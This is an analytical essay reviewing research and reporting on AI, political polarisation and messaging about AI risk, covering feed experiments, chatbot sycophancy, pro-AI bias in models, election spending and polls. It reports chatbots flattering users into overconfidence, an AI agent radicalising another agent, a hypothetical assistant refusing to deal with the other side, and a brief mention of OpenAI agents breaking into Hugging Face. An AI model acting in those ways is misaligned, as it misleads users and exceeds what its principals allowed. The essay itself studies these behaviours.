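In a 2025 experiment published in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostile material appeared in people's X feeds. They recruited 1,256 American partisans who used X and had them install a browser extension during the summer of the 2024 election campaign. Each time a participant opened X, the extension sent the feed to a language model, which checked every political post for eight features, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of the posts participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

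After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that matched the participants' own politics. Comparison groups in both experiments kept their normal feeds. The day after the week ended, participants rated the other party on a feeling thermometer.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
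|---|---|---|
| Participants, including the comparison group | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Change in anger while using the feed (0 to 100 scale) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Most participants didn't notice that their feeds had changed, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effect was similar for both parties. The changes in anger had faded by the final survey, and nobody measured whether the changes in warmth lasted beyond the day after the experiment.

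The experiment that added posts is more relevant to the claim about AI, because a hostile campaign also adds material. Adding an average of only 11 posts a day cooled people's feelings by about as much as removing 85 a day had warmed them. This could mean that attacks on opponents by people on one's own side are especially effective, but the confidence intervals are too wide to compare the two results with much confidence.

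An operator would still find it hard to show each person 11 posts a day, or about 76 a week. Most of the Russian operation's content on Twitter reached only a few users. A platform's owner could do it easily by using the same kind of language model to find and promote the most hostile posts, without writing any.

Piccardi and colleagues also found that opposition to cooperation between the parties was one of the features of posts associated with colder feelings. This result was also exploratory and doesn't prove that such posts caused the change, but an opponent of a bipartisan AI bill would want to spread this kind of message.

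In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer experiment with 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025. It covered Facebook, Reddit and X at once and tested five ways of making feeds less divisive. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts, another did the same while demoting insults and outrage, and a third added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum. The other two favoured political posts that defied party stereotypes or that both parties were likely to value.

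Taken together, the five reduced the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. The gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so Stray and colleagues equate this to reversing two and a half years of polarisation. Participants felt warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own, so hostility fell by less than 1.5 degrees.

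Only two of the five methods had a statistically significant effect on their own: adding news, and promoting constructive posts while demoting outrage. The researchers examined ten main outcomes, and if none had changed and all were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one passing the usual test of significance. However, the estimates for all five methods were in the direction of less hostility. The result also resembles those of Piccardi and colleagues and of an earlier experiment by Levy, in which following news outlets from the other side narrowed the gap by about one degree. The effect is most plausibly real but small.

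The new feeds in the experiment did not detectably change people's estimates of support for partisan violence. Beliefs about opponents might therefore be harder to change than feelings about them, though a question about violence covers only a small part of what Dana thinks Republicans are like.

### Switching the whole algorithm on or off

In other large experiments, researchers worked with Meta to change Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 American election. They replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, or reduced posts from sources that shared the user's politics. None of these changes detectably affected hostility or polarisation.

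*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes the last of these experiments. Most of what active American users saw on Facebook came from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, but only a small proportion of it was explicitly about politics or news. The intervention substantially reduced posts from like-minded sources, which also removed some of the uncivil content. People's feelings about the other party stayed the same, which is not very surprising if few of the removed posts were about politics.

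Switching X's algorithmic feed on or off did not affect hostility between the parties in an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. They did not need X's permission because the platform already let users choose between the two feeds.

Switching the algorithm on moved people's policy priorities and views on current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations, but switching it off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because people follow accounts the algorithm shows them and keep following them after it is switched off. People who had switched it on were more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed.

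They offer this as a reason why Meta's experiments, which only switched an algorithm off, found no effect. It's a good explanation for the results on political opinions, but not for those on hostility, because switching X's algorithm on had no effect on hostility either.

| Study | What changed | Length | Result for hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Nothing; people rated tweets from two feeds | One sitting | Worse feelings after the algorithm's tweets |
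| Piccardi and colleagues | Number of hostile posts | One week | 2 to 2.5 degrees in the expected direction |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings on three platforms | Up to six months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Meta's 2020 experiments | Chronological order, reshares or like-minded sources | Up to three months for chronological order | No detectable effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on or off | Seven weeks | No detectable effect |

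The most important difference is probably that Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts, whereas switching an algorithm on or off changes nearly everything in the feed at once. On X, the algorithmic feed contained 27% more posts from political activists than the chronological one, 22% more from entertainment accounts and 58% fewer from news organisations. A user might see both more political anger and more entertainment, and their effects on hostility could partly offset each other.

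Results also depend on when and how researchers ask about hostility. Milli and colleagues asked about feelings straight after each tweet, when any effect should be strongest. The other studies asked people for general ratings of the parties, which reflect years of experience. Timing and choice of participants could also have affected the results. Piccardi and colleagues ran their study during an election campaign and screened out people who saw little political content, while Gauthier and colleagues ran theirs in a quieter year.

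Duration doesn't explain the pattern very well. If feeds needed months to affect people, the one-week experiment should have found the smallest effect. An effect may appear quickly and fade as people get used to their new feeds, but the six-month experiment still found a reduction at the end.

The results also conflict less than they seem to. Piccardi and colleagues' estimates are compatible with an effect of well under one degree, which a study of a less targeted change could easily miss. No experiment that changes feeds for a few thousand people can measure what would happen if a platform changed everyone's. Politicians and journalists might write differently to suit the new ranking, and users would be affected by changes in one another's behaviour as well as in their own feeds. Stray and colleagues expect these wider effects to be larger than the ones they measured. The same would apply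 to a change that promoted hostility.

Gauthier and colleagues' results may matter more for the other half of the claim, that joint responses to AI risk are weakening. If a feed can change people's opinions on policy in seven weeks without affecting their hostility towards the other camp, it might change their opinions on regulating AI in the same way.

### ChatGPT and the tone of Reddit

Chatbots might affect hostility differently from feeds, because they help people write posts as well as read them. Wang and colleagues examined 6.9 million posts and comments on r/politics from around the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They found that liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, while the language became slightly more civil.

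They measured each comment's political slant by its vocabulary. Phrases that Republicans in Congress used more often than Democrats in 2021, such as "illegal immigrants", counted as conservative, and phrases that Democrats used more often, such as "gun violence", counted as liberal. The score runs from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). They measured civility with one program that estimates how many readers would call a comment toxic and another that measures how close its words are in meaning to "hate".

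The researchers compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's launch with the same months a year earlier, to separate its effect from the normal change between autumn and winter. For example, if liberals' average score fell by 0.004 after the launch and had fallen by 0.001 at the same point the year before, the estimated effect would be −0.003. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two years would have followed the same pattern without ChatGPT.

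The estimates were about −0.003 for liberals and +0.003 for conservatives. Wang and colleagues describe this as enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Such a small shift could do that only if most comments score very close together. Toxicity fell by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173, and the hostility score fell by 0.004 from an average of 0.504, both reductions of around 1%.

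The proposed explanation for the growing division is sycophancy. Comments that looked AI-assisted shifted towards the position of the post they answered. This strengthened agreement within camps and softened disagreement between them, but the first effect was larger. The shift towards the extremes was also about four times as large among less active users, whose writing showed more signs of AI.

Wang and colleagues checked for other causes by pretending that ChatGPT had launched earlier, including three weeks and six months before the real date, and found no sign that comments were already becoming more extreme. But these checks might not reveal a weakness in the design. The researchers classified people as liberal or conservative using comments from June to November 2021, and the last three of those months are also the "before" period in the comparison year.

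Suppose a man with no real leaning happens to use some Republican phrases in a few comments in autumn 2021. His average is +0.003, so he counts as a conservative. That winter his average returns to its usual zero, a change of −0.003. A year later, he averages zero both before and after ChatGPT's launch. Subtracting the first year's change from the second year's gives +0.003, so ChatGPT appears to have made him more conservative even though his leaning hasn't changed.

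The same thing would happen in reverse for supposed liberals. The error would also be larger for less active users, since a handful of comments is a less reliable guide to someone's views. It would produce the pattern that Wang and colleagues found, including the sudden change at the end of November. It may not account for all of the result, but until someone repeats the analysis with a separate period for classifying people, the study is weak evidence that ChatGPT increased division.

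The evidence for the link to sycophancy also has problems. AI-detection software gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being human, even though much of the sample dates from before ChatGPT existed. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by labelling the 30% of comments that looked least human as AI-assisted, so the label reflects how comments ranked, not how many people used AI. Counting phrases also can't distinguish support from criticism. A reply that mentions "voter ID laws" to attack them still counts as leaning conservative, so longer replies that repeat the original post's words could look sycophantic even when they disagree with it.

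The timing of the midterm elections might affect the finding on civility, though the way Wang and colleagues classified people doesn't. In 2022 the "before" period included the campaign and election day, and the "after" period was mostly quieter. The comparison year had no such elections, so the end of the campaign could explain some of the improvement. Comments that looked human-written also became less hostile. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that polite AI text changed how everyone behaved, but it would also fit with people calming down after an election.

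Even a real improvement in tone would not show that the camps disliked each other less, and Wang and colleagues note that they measured text, not beliefs. A chatbot could help someone write a courteous, well-organised comment arguing that Democrats have deliberately ruined towns like Carol's. The comment would score low for toxicity, but Carol might find it more convincing than an insult.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

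On Reddit, a sycophantic reply can agree with someone from the other party, but in a private conversation the user is the only person to agree with. If a user complains about Democrats to a sycophantic chatbot, its sycophancy would not lead it to moderate those views.

Agreement of this kind can make people overconfident. Suppose Carol is 70% sure that Democrats wrote the AI bill to control people like her. She thinks her chatbot would agree with her 80% of the time if she were right and 20% of the time if she were wrong. If she is correct about the chatbot, its agreement should make her about 90% sure. But if it agrees with users 95% of the time whether they are right or wrong, its agreement isn't evidence, and she should still be 70% sure. Dana could ask the same chatbot about Republicans and become just as confident of the opposite story.

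This example illustrates how sycophancy could divide people, but it isn't evidence of how often that happens. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which uncritical validation of people's views made their attitudes more extreme and reduced their willingness to help others. If the effect extends to politics, it would fit the weak version of the claim about AI, because nobody would have to run a campaign and the company would only have to train its chatbot to please its customers.

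Sycophancy could also work against a campaign to persuade people that AI is safe, because a sycophantic bot would tend to agree with worried users. It would leave Dana more certain of whatever she already believed, so if she feared AI, she might support the testing bill more strongly.

Seckin and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to deliberate radicalisation, but it had no human participants. One AI played a person whose background came from one of 3,309 respondents to an American survey. Another AI tried to make it more extreme, either about a belief it already considered important or about one it didn't. After every five turns of a 30-turn conversation, the first AI rated the belief's supporters and opponents on a feeling thermometer and answered questions about money, time and violence.

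The gap between its ratings grew in both cases, and grew more when the second AI built on an important belief. Of the tactics the researchers compared, criticising opponents produced the largest commitments of time and the greatest acceptance of violence, but it affected the thermometer gap less than some other tactics did. Praise and agreement were also tested, and neither involved mentioning an enemy.

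This doesn't show what would happen to Carol. Both AIs ran on the same small model, and a model that tends to agree with whoever it is talking to may just give answers that seem to fit the conversation. Seckin and colleagues tried to rule this out by checking other beliefs. Related beliefs also became more extreme, while unrelated ones changed little, but a model that had learned which opinions usually go together would produce the same pattern. Many of the beliefs were also mild ones that few people would hate anyone over, such as the belief that retirement improves people's lives.

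The experiment suggests a way AI could cause division without persuading any humans. If people give their political views to AI agents that act for them, a hostile agent might influence those agents instead. An assistant that had become more extreme than its owner could refuse to deal with the other side or choose angrier news for its owner.

### Measuring AI-made hostility

A direct test of the claim would randomly assign people to talk to an AI that tries to make them despise the other party, then measure how they feel about that party and whether they will cooperate with its supporters. None of the persuasion or feed experiments did this.

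Such a test raises an ethical problem because participants could leave with a lower opinion of their neighbours or relatives, and explaining the experiment afterwards might not undo the damage. Warning them at the start would be fairer, but it would put them on their guard, which could make the bot's effect look smaller than it would be in real use. Piccardi and colleagues did increase people's exposure to hostility, but participants had agreed to take part, the change lasted a week, and the posts were already circulating on X.

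Their results suggest a safer way to study hostile chatbots. Removing hostile posts warmed people's feelings toward the other party about as much as adding such posts cooled them. If the same is true of conversations, researchers could learn something about the harm a hostile bot might do by testing one that tries to reduce hostility. But both estimates are so uncertain that their similar size could be a coincidence, and conversations may not work like feeds. It's probably easier to confirm a person's low opinion of the other party than to improve it.

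If a campaign reached one American in ten with enough material to produce a 2.5-degree drop, the national average would fall by 0.25 degrees, less than half a year's usual growth in the gap between the parties. A platform that reached half the population could cause a drop of 1.25 degrees, or about two years' growth. These rough estimates assume that AI-written attacks work as well as the posts in the experiment and that the effect lasts as long as the exposure does.

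AI-written attacks could be stronger than that, because an AI can answer Carol's objections, which a post in her feed can't. They could also be weaker, since the posts in the feed experiment seemed to come from people on the participants' own side, and Carol might not care what a chatbot thinks of Democrats.

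## Messages that AI is safe, and who sends them

Carol may not care what a chatbot tells her about Democrats, but she might listen to what it tells her about AI. If chatbots routinely played down the dangers of AI, complacency could spread through millions of ordinary conversations without anyone running a campaign.

### What chatbots tell people about AI

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for a preference for AI in 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They first asked each model 100 questions about the best investments, subjects to study, jobs and fields to start a company in, and had it rank five answers to each. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually ranked first when it did. Nearly every list of subjects to study included it, compared with 41% of the investment lists.

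This might be good advice, so the researchers also compared the models' estimates with official American records. They matched AI jobs with similar jobs outside AI and asked the models to estimate the salaries. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others. Giving a job an AI-related title, with nothing else changed, raised the estimate by about 10% on average. In the records, the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than their matches. The models also overestimated how many qualifications AI courses award, by about 28% more than for courses in related subjects such as cybersecurity.

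These findings don't show whether models consider AI dangerous. A careers adviser can recommend nuclear engineering and still think reactors need strict inspection. The questions also asked for the "best" or "most promising" options, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite other work in which such wording made models recommend AI more often. They also mention a more relevant study by Bojic and colleagues, which found that models were more positive than people about artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

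The bias could still affect a bill indirectly. People who trained for AI jobs or bought AI shares on a chatbot's advice might oppose rules that could cost them money. But the study didn't test whether the advice changed anybody's decisions or their politics.

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models in November 2026 to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. AI researchers had answered the same question in a 2023 survey.

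| | Models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 10% | 5% |
| Mean answer | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The models' median estimate of extinction risk is higher than the researchers', but their mean is lower because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. On either measure, a one-in-ten chance of extinction is hardly reassuring. In 88% of cases, the models' answers also gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, so they did not avoid the subject of misaligned AI.

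A chatbot that tells everybody the chance is 10% might worry someone who thought it was 1% and reassure someone who thought it was 50%. Kauk makes the related point that AI systems may give the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among people. The cheapest models also gave lower figures. Kauk's statistical model puts a typical answer at 7.0% for a model that costs $0.03 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and at 13.2% for one that costs $16. People who use cheap models might therefore get a slightly more reassuring answer.

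Kauk used a single English prompt that required a number. A worried user who chats for half an hour might get a quite different answer, particularly from a sycophantic chatbot. A model's usual answer also doesn't limit what an operator can use it for. Nearly all the models in Chen and colleagues' experiments argued either side when instructed, so a model that answers "10%" could probably still write Dana a fluent letter calling AI risk a scare story.

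### Shifting beliefs about the danger

Researchers have mostly tested whether warnings about AI raise concern, not whether reassurance lowers it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, examined whether talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. According to their summary, quoted in the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, 10,800 people in three online experiments read headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. Throughout, people were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

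In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' opinions, and found that it had little effect. They also gave 97 Americans excerpts from articles about severe dangers, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. These readers came to see AI's effect on society less favourably and lost some confidence that testing can make AI safe. The excerpts had no clear effect on whether they thought people could lose control of AI.

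The result on testing is awkward for supporters of the testing bill, because a voter who hears that AI is terrifying may conclude that tests are pointless. That is closer to the defeatism in Park and Tegmark's model than to support for a law. The result is also the less certain of the two. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, and the analysis of the warnings had no comparison group. If the second set of questions tended to produce gloomier answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even if the reading had no effect.

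Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is closer to people's daily lives, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. They come from campaigning and policy organisations, so they have a practical interest in which messages work.

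These studies show that beliefs about AI can change after a short reading. None of them had a chatbot spend several minutes assuring people that AI was harmless, so they don't show how much less worried a chatbot could make people. The best available guess comes from the experiments on other policies, but those covered issues on which people were not hearing about new accidents every month.

### Election money

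The largest organised effort on the AI industry's behalf in 2026 was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It began in August 2025 and followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The method is to raise an enormous fund, help friendly candidates in both parties and punish unfriendly ones. Its affiliate Think Big handles Democrats, and another, American Mission, handles Republicans. A non-profit arm, Build American AI, can run ads on issues without naming its donors.

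The Public First network, on the other side, wants stricter regulation. Anthropic contributed about half of the $80 million that the network's group Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The spending totals and election results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

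| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent funders | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

So the side that wanted more regulation spent more. Leading the Future's better record of wins is weak evidence of its influence, since many of its candidates had safe seats. Both networks also avoided contests where they might have had to persuade the general public. According to an analysis by The Intercept, reported by HR NEWS, they put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into competitive general-election races.

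Leading the Future opposed only one candidate by name, Alex Bores, at least up to June. As a New York state legislator, Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to disclose information about their safety practices. He then ran for Congress in a safe Democratic district in Manhattan, with proposals that included independent safety tests and a possible kill switch. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and he lost the June primary to Micah Lasher by about four points.

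Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* gives several reasons not to credit the ads with this result. Groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting Bores, over twice as much as Leading the Future spent attacking him. Lasher had the retiring congressman's endorsement and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10% chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race and a 31% chance the day before the vote. Some commentators thought the attacks had made him famous.

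The ads may have influenced other politicians as well as voters. Bores warned that the spending would deter them from regulating AI, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Legislators in other states could be deterred without knowing whether the ads lost Bores any votes. However, Bores, whom the network opposed, lost to Lasher, who is also a critic of the industry. Lasher said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take instructions from either side's AI companies, and he had promised to support a national halt to building data centres.

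### What the ads talk about

The ads against Bores attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company, and for taking donations from its employees, rather than claiming that AI was safe. The network presumably expected Democratic primary voters to dislike the company. The attack was odd because Leading the Future itself claimed the support of Palantir executives, as The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* reports. Palantir denied that the company had funded the network.

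Build American AI had a more positive message. Its ads asked people for their contact details to help the industry "beat China" and keep jobs in America. By early March it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on the ads and gathered at least 500,000 names, at about a dollar each. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* contrasts this spending with the group's description of the list as a grassroots movement. The same article points out that Public First Action presented itself as an opponent of "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

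WIRED reported that the group also paid social media influencers, and The Insider and IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarise its reporting. The first round of videos mixed family life with praise for American AI. For the second, marketing agencies offered $5,000 a video to creators who would warn that China might overtake the United States. A suggested script had the speaker worry about China getting her children's personal data and taking American jobs. OpenAI said it had no corporate ties to Build American AI or Leading the Future and had given them no money.

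Someone could fully accept that AI is extremely dangerous and that humans might lose control of it, and still conclude from the warnings about China that America should build it first. If Carol and Dana both find that persuasive, they could stop supporting the testing bill without becoming complacent about AI or angrier at each other's party. The warnings about China would hurt a treaty more directly, because they make people distrust the country whose signature matters most.

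Model Republic's November 2026 investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably received money to share articles about AI. This is closer to the letter that Carol received. The links to the articles passed through a tracking address that the investigation connects to Urban Legend, a marketing firm for right-wing influencers. Some articles attacked "AI doomers", while others condemned Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended selling advanced chips to China. Only three took a cautious line on AI.

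These posts take a dislike that conservatives already feel and direct it at people who worry about AI and companies that talk about safety. At least one of the sites involved, Lyceum, also seems to have used AI to write much of its material. But the evidence of payment is mostly circumstantial, and Urban Legend declined to comment. The campaigns also had different purposes, since defending chip sales to China conflicts with the influencer videos about the Chinese threat. Nobody has found matching posts that tell Democrats to despise Republicans and stay calm about AI.

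Other advertising is about local nuisances. Wilkins (2026), in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads*, describes technology executives paying to improve the reputation of data centres. HR NEWS finds that people are more upset about data centres' effect on electricity bills than about abstract dangers. Little of this paid material directly reassures people about catastrophe. A sender who wants to stop a law has good reason to avoid such reassurance, because telling people not to worry about extinction reminds them that some people do worry about it.

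### The industry's argument

Leading the Future says it wants national guardrails, and it opposes what it calls a patchwork of state laws. In Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, its co-leader Zac Moffatt calls for a national regulatory framework and promises a more prosperous future. The network's statement after Bores's defeat also mentions protecting children, creating jobs and winning the race against China.

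There are reasonable arguments against strict state AI laws. If every state wrote its own rules, a company offering the same model nationwide would need lawyers to handle fifty sets of them, which a start-up can afford less easily than OpenAI can. A New York law also doesn't bind a laboratory in Beijing. If it slowed American companies but not Chinese ones, the danger might stay the same while the United States lost influence over how anyone handled it. Slower growth would also be a real loss if it delayed cheaper medicine or higher wages by ten years.

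However, a single national rulebook could be strict or lax, and it could require tougher tests than any state does. In practice, the two sides disagree about what should happen until Congress passes a law. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told Bloomberg that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate, according to NDTV Profit. He meant this as advice to build a broad coalition, but it also means that 41 senators can block a bill. If states have to wait for Congress and Congress does nothing, there will be no law at all. The best test of the network's sincerity would be whether it supports a strict federal bill that has a chance of passing.

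The candidates the group backs may not adopt its positions. It spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state regulations that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates it helped most, said after the election that AI might cure cancer but could also "destroy our kids".

### Tobacco and fossil fuels

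People who suspect the AI industry of spreading complacency often point to cigarettes. In January 1954, after experiments had linked tar to cancer in mice, the American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were not harmful and promised to pay for research. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how the companies then funded work on other possible causes of disease and helped sceptical scientists reach journalists, who felt obliged to report both sides. An executive at Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker, wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product". The companies only needed the safety of smoking to seem an open question, because smokers could then carry on smoking and legislators could put off voting while they waited for a final answer.

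Cigarette consumption per American adult kept rising until 1963. Addiction and ordinary advertising explain some of that rise, so it doesn't show how much the tobacco companies' efforts to spread doubt achieved. Their campaign eventually failed. By 2006, when a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades, far fewer Americans smoked.

Fossil-fuel companies used similar methods. A 1998 draft plan by the American Petroleum Institute's working group defined victory partly as average citizens recognising "uncertainties in climate science". Yet the most effective arguments against a climate treaty may have been about fairness and money. Before the Kyoto conference of 1997, industry groups ran ads saying that the proposed agreement would exempt countries such as China and India and raise American prices. That July the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that spared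 developing countries or seriously harmed the economy. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. This joint response failed without a partisan split, on grounds much like those in the AI ads about China.

The comparison with tobacco is weaker on the evidence. By 1964 scientists could count the smokers who had died, but there has been no AI takeover to study, and the researchers in the 2023 survey gave answers from 0% to 100%. Somebody who doubts that AI will cause extinction may be honest, and may be right. The case against the tobacco companies also depended on internal documents showing that they knew more than they admitted, and no comparable collection of documents about AI is public.

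### Executives who give the warning themselves

An even bigger difference is that the people who run AI companies keep saying in public that their products are dangerous, which tobacco executives in 1954 did not do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for a slower pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Such statements from the industry's most famous spokesmen would undermine any single industry campaign to keep people calm.

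Critics reply that companies can warn and lobby at the same time. They said this of the open letters of 2023, which called for a pause in AI research or compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) records the complaint that some prominent signatories were executives who could have paused development themselves. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson described one letter as "openly regulatory interference". On this view, warnings about the distant future make a product sound powerful and divert attention from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the claim that warnings divert attention, at least for headlines.

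OpenAI's record of both warning and lobbying reflects some hypocrisy, but more so a divided company. The Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future in 2025, while the company's leaders continued to speak about catastrophic risks. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the couple's political giving over the whole election cycle at $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. But the money was personal, and the company's employees objected to it. NDTV Profit reports that their protests after the Bores race led Brockman to withdraw a further $25 million he had planned to give. OpenAI also made a sacrifice when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, as Reuters reported in September.

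The reply works less well against Anthropic, whose spending is consistent with its warnings. A sceptic can still say that strict rules would suit a rich company that already employs many safety researchers. When Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes, its competitors similarly complained that the law would protect the market leader. But even if Anthropic campaigned for stricter rules out of self-interest, it still paid for voters to hear the opposite of the message that Carol and Dana received.

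Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he also said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Andreessen and Horowitz, who invest in AI companies, gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, by Miller and colleagues' count. Voters therefore hear both alarm and reassurance from people who profit from AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear those voters more than the industry's money.

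## What the public believes about AI risk, and how party lines are forming

Most polls show majorities worried about AI, which suggests that reassurance is failing to calm Republicans, Democrats or both. In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

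At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that 62% of voters thought AI could endanger humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime. Reassurance may have offset the bad news, or most people inclined to worry may have been worried already.

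Democrats and Republicans agree more about regulating AI at home than about working with other countries. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), nearly eight in ten registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Majorities of both parties (83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans) put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act independently, with six in ten Democrats for coordination and six in ten Republicans against it.

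Evidence from other countries is thinner. In early November, Russian Field and Naked Science surveyed 1,800 Russian adults, and 59% called fears of losing control of AI justified, while 31% called them exaggerated. Russians over 60 were more worried than those under 30, by 68% to 49%, whereas in the AP-NORC poll younger Americans were more concerned about the speed of AI. A treaty might need Russia's support, and the survey gives no sign that the Russian public is complacent, though public worry probably puts less pressure on the government there than it would in a democracy.

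### How far apart the parties are

AI can look like a bipartisan or a partisan issue depending on how serious a risk pollsters ask about. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) counted everyone who thought AI at least somewhat risky for society, and found almost no difference between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) counted only people who thought the risks very serious, and found a 24-point gap. The table adds an earlier pair of YouGov polls, one by Narrative Strategies (2026), a public relations firm, and one by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania.

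| View | Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, July | 85% | 84% |
| Worried about losing control of powerful AI | Narrative Strategies, June | 44% | 50% |
| AI is advancing too fast | YouGov, May | 77% | 68% |
| AI is advancing too fast | YouGov, July | 68% | 56% |
| The government does too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 80% | 58% |
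| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% |

Opinion on loss of control, the danger that matters most for the claim, did not clearly divide by party in early summer. The six-point Republican lead in the Narrative Strategies poll is weak evidence of a real difference, because the firm didn't draw a random sample, and even a random sample with about 400 supporters of each party could produce such a gap by chance. Cawley (2026), in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, describes a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, that also found only small party differences on loss of control and on requiring an off switch.

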